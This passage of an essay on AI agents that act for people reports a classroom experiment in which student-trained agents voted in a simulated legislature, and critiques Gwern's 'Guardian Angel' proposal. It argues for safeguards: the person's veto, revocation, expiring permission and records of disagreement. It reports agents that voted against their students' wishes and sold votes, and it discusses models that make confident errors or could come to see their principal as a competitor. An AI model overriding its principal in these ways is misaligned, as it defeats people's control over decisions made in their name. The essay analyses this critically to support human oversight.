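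On average, the agents matched their students' votes 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Two agents matched all ten votes. If every agent had a 62% chance of matching each vote, two or more perfect scores would occur in only about 3% of such classes, so those two students may have done something right, or may just have had predictable views. One noticed that the agent kept asking about subjects she had already covered, and demanded ten questions that would be really hard for her. The other told the agent to argue with him. Hall and his co-authors write that it sometimes felt more like letting Claude think for them, which is weak evidence of the third route.

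A week later, Hall and his assistants put the agents in a simulated legislature to vote on the three most divisive proposals. Each agent had 100 tokens and could pay others to change their votes. Students could watch their agents' reasoning but could not edit, redirect or veto the agents' actions, and the software enforced any deal an agent accepted.

One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least and spent the tokens on the other two proposals. The student thought this was just what he would have wanted. Another agent voted against all of its student's preferences and gave no clear reason. A third switched sides on the proposal that mattered most to its student, who suspected that she had taught it what she believed but not how strongly she believed it. Many agents gave tokens to others that were already voting their way.

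The two students whose agents voted against their wishes were overridden, because the chamber counted those votes while the students watched. The agents were unreliable, and the rules gave the students no way to stop them. The agents don't seem to have judged that the students were mistaken, so an override doesn't require a clever or wilful model. The evidence is thin, since it comes from a teacher's account of a single run with play money and a weak model. Hall and his co-authors say they don't yet know which features of the chamber mattered.

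There would be further problems if the votes mattered. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) warns that AI representatives may predict some groups' preferences less accurately than others', and that small shareholders may stop paying attention once they have delegated everything. Hall's students noticed the betrayals because they were watching a screen, but a shareholder who hasn't opened the app in two years would not notice them.

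### Whether a Guardian Angel deserves the trust you give yourself

Gwern counts the agent that voted against its student as an example of what is wrong with chatbots, which have no particular loyalty to their users. He designed his Guardian Angel to avoid this problem. It would train on everything its user has written, and keep training as new text arrives, instead of reading a file about them. It would also keep a log of their interactions that it could add to but never delete from, so that a later, better language model could learn from the whole record.

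It would also ask a lot of questions. Several versions of the model would run side by side, and where they disagreed it would consult the principal and train on the answer, so that it need not make the same mistake twice. The questions would be frequent at first and then decline to a few hard ones each day. Gwern insists that an angel that never asks is not trustworthy. He adds three principles:

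- **Enhancement.** The angel should amplify the principal and not replace them for somebody else's benefit.
- **Sovereignty.** It should not manipulate, control or guide the principal in any way that doesn't derive from the principal.
- **Self-actualisation.** It should help the principal develop their own ideals, morals and personality.

This is a proposal, and in mid-2026 Gwern was only exploring a simple prototype trained on his own writing. Still, the proposal addresses several of the dangers above. Continual retraining lets the present Ana correct the model, and sovereignty rules out an employer's model that nudges her towards longer hours.

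But questions protect Ana only when the model detects its own uncertainty, and an override typically happens when it is confident. Suppose her angel makes 1,000 small decisions a day and gets about 99% of them right. That leaves about ten mistakes a day, and if the model is confident in those decisions, none will trigger a question. Gwern points out that larger models estimate their own uncertainty more accurately, which should reduce the number of confident mistakes, but versions trained on the same records could still agree on a wrong answer.

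The log can also favour views the person has since abandoned. If Ana has ten years of messages and changed her mind about her career a year ago, about nine-tenths of the record predates the change. Training on new text as it arrives would favour her present view, but each time the builder moves to a new language model and trains it on the whole log, the old view could outweigh the new one again, without anyone having intended it. To prevent this, the builder would have to mark which statements she has since withdrawn.

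Sovereignty and self-actualisation can also conflict. One reader who replied to Gwern gave the example of someone who wants help to stay committed to a marriage and later wants help to leave it. If the angel encourages her to stay, it follows her own ideals, as sovereignty requires, but she may have outgrown them. Gwern would have the angel settle hard questions about values by asking the principal, and by asking more questions if that isn't enough. He also thinks drift in the angel's values is acceptable if it is too slow to matter within a lifetime. But if Ana talks to the angel every day and her values drift along with its values, she will approve of each change, so asking her won't reveal the problem.

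Gwern claims that you can trust such a model as much as yourself. That depends on the model capturing your values and personality, which current models do poorly. He would agree, and complains that a 2026 model imitates him worse than GPT-3 did in 2020. The more interesting question is whether you could trust a model that much if it did capture your values and personality.

Ana doesn't trust herself much, because she knows she gives in to her manager and stays late when she means to go home. A perfect copy would have the same weaknesses, and if the builder removes them, the model is no longer a copy. Gwern wants the angel's work to be like the principal's but of higher quality. A reader replied that this phrase hides nearly all the difficulty of making an AI safe.

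The same reader pointed out that a copy of your values isn't necessarily your ally, because some values refer to whoever holds them. Ana wants to outrank her classmate. A model with an exact copy of that desire would want to outrank the classmate *itself*, and might come to see Ana as another competitor. Ana also wants to spend Sundays with her father, and having her model keep him company instead wouldn't satisfy her. The builder would have to change each such desire to refer to Ana. The resulting model would be devoted to serving her, which may well be what she needs, but it would no longer be an exact copy of her.

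Trusting yourself also differs from trusting a reliable adviser. When Ana decides to stay late and regrets it, she made the decision herself and can decide differently tomorrow. Nobody has to work out whom to obey when she changes her mind, because she is the only party involved. A model of Ana is a second party, however similar the two were at first, so she has to be able to overrule it. The model is like a very able person who holds her power of attorney. She might trust that person with nearly everything and still want to be able to cancel the arrangement.

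Gwern's most ambitious suggestions would make it difficult for people to cancel their models' decisions. He imagines models of every member of the US Congress holding an emergency debate while the members sleep, and military models that keep "some version" of humans involved as weapons get faster. He hopes the people could catch up afterwards and correct any errors before events go too far. That might work for a routine resolution, but it seems less likely to work for a military decision.

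### Safeguards

The simplest protection is a rule that the living person's word takes precedence. If Ana and her model disagree about a decision that is hers to make, Ana's choice stands. The rule should apply whether or not the model agrees, because a model that has concluded she doesn't mean what she says would also find reasons to make an exception. Hall's chamber enforced bribes in software regardless of what an agent said afterwards, and a calendar or bank could enforce Ana's veto the same way.

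Giving Ana precedence over her model leads to the wrong decision when she is mistaken, as in the 200 errors in 1,000. It also lets anyone who can pass for her overrule the model. For decisions she can't undo, such as selling her flat, a short delay and a second confirmation would catch some of her mistakes and some impostors, while leaving the final decision to her. If she has lost the ability to decide, the rule doesn't settle what to do, and Dworkin and Dresser disagree about such cases.

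**Revocation** is the power to withdraw the model's permission altogether. Ana should be able to do this without giving reasons, and other people need to find out, or her manager will go on writing to the model. Revocation can't undo what the model has already done. If the model accepted the promotion on Monday and Ana revokes its permission on Tuesday, she still has to resign. Revocation also doesn't help someone who relies on the model so heavily that she feels unable to manage without it, so Ana should sometimes switch it off for a week to find out whether she can.

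Ana's permission could **expire** every year unless she renewed it, so that it would end even if she didn't notice a problem and revoke it. If she changes her mind about 9% of her priorities in a year, as in the earlier example of the frozen copy, and seldom changes back, a model that nobody updates will be out of date on about a quarter of them after three years. She might renew the permission without checking the model, as people accept terms and conditions without reading them. She could instead answer twenty new questions before seeing the model's answers, and renew the permission only for the kinds of decision on which her answers and the model's agree. A permission meant for a time when she can't speak for herself needs a different rule, because it would be useless if it lapsed a month after her accident.

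People also need an easy way to correct what a model says for them without withdrawing permission altogether. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* describes Habermolt, a system in which an agent interviews someone, writes what it learns into its memory and uses that memory to take part in a discussion. People can update what their agent says as their views change. This makes correction a routine part of being represented rather than a sign of failure, but it helps only those who come back to check.

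Finally, the system could keep **records of disagreement** that list what the model predicted, what Ana said, which verdict was followed and what she thought of it a few months later. Over time, Ana could see which subjects the model tends to get wrong, and whether she has stopped disagreeing with it. She might find that she usually ends up siding with the model about money but hardly ever about her father, and delegate accordingly.

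Such a record could also harm Ana. If it shows that she regretted 30 of the 50 times she rejected the model's advice, her employer or a relative might use it to argue that she should no longer be able to overrule the model. Ana should therefore control who sees the record, and the model's builder should not let the model use it to decide when to obey her.
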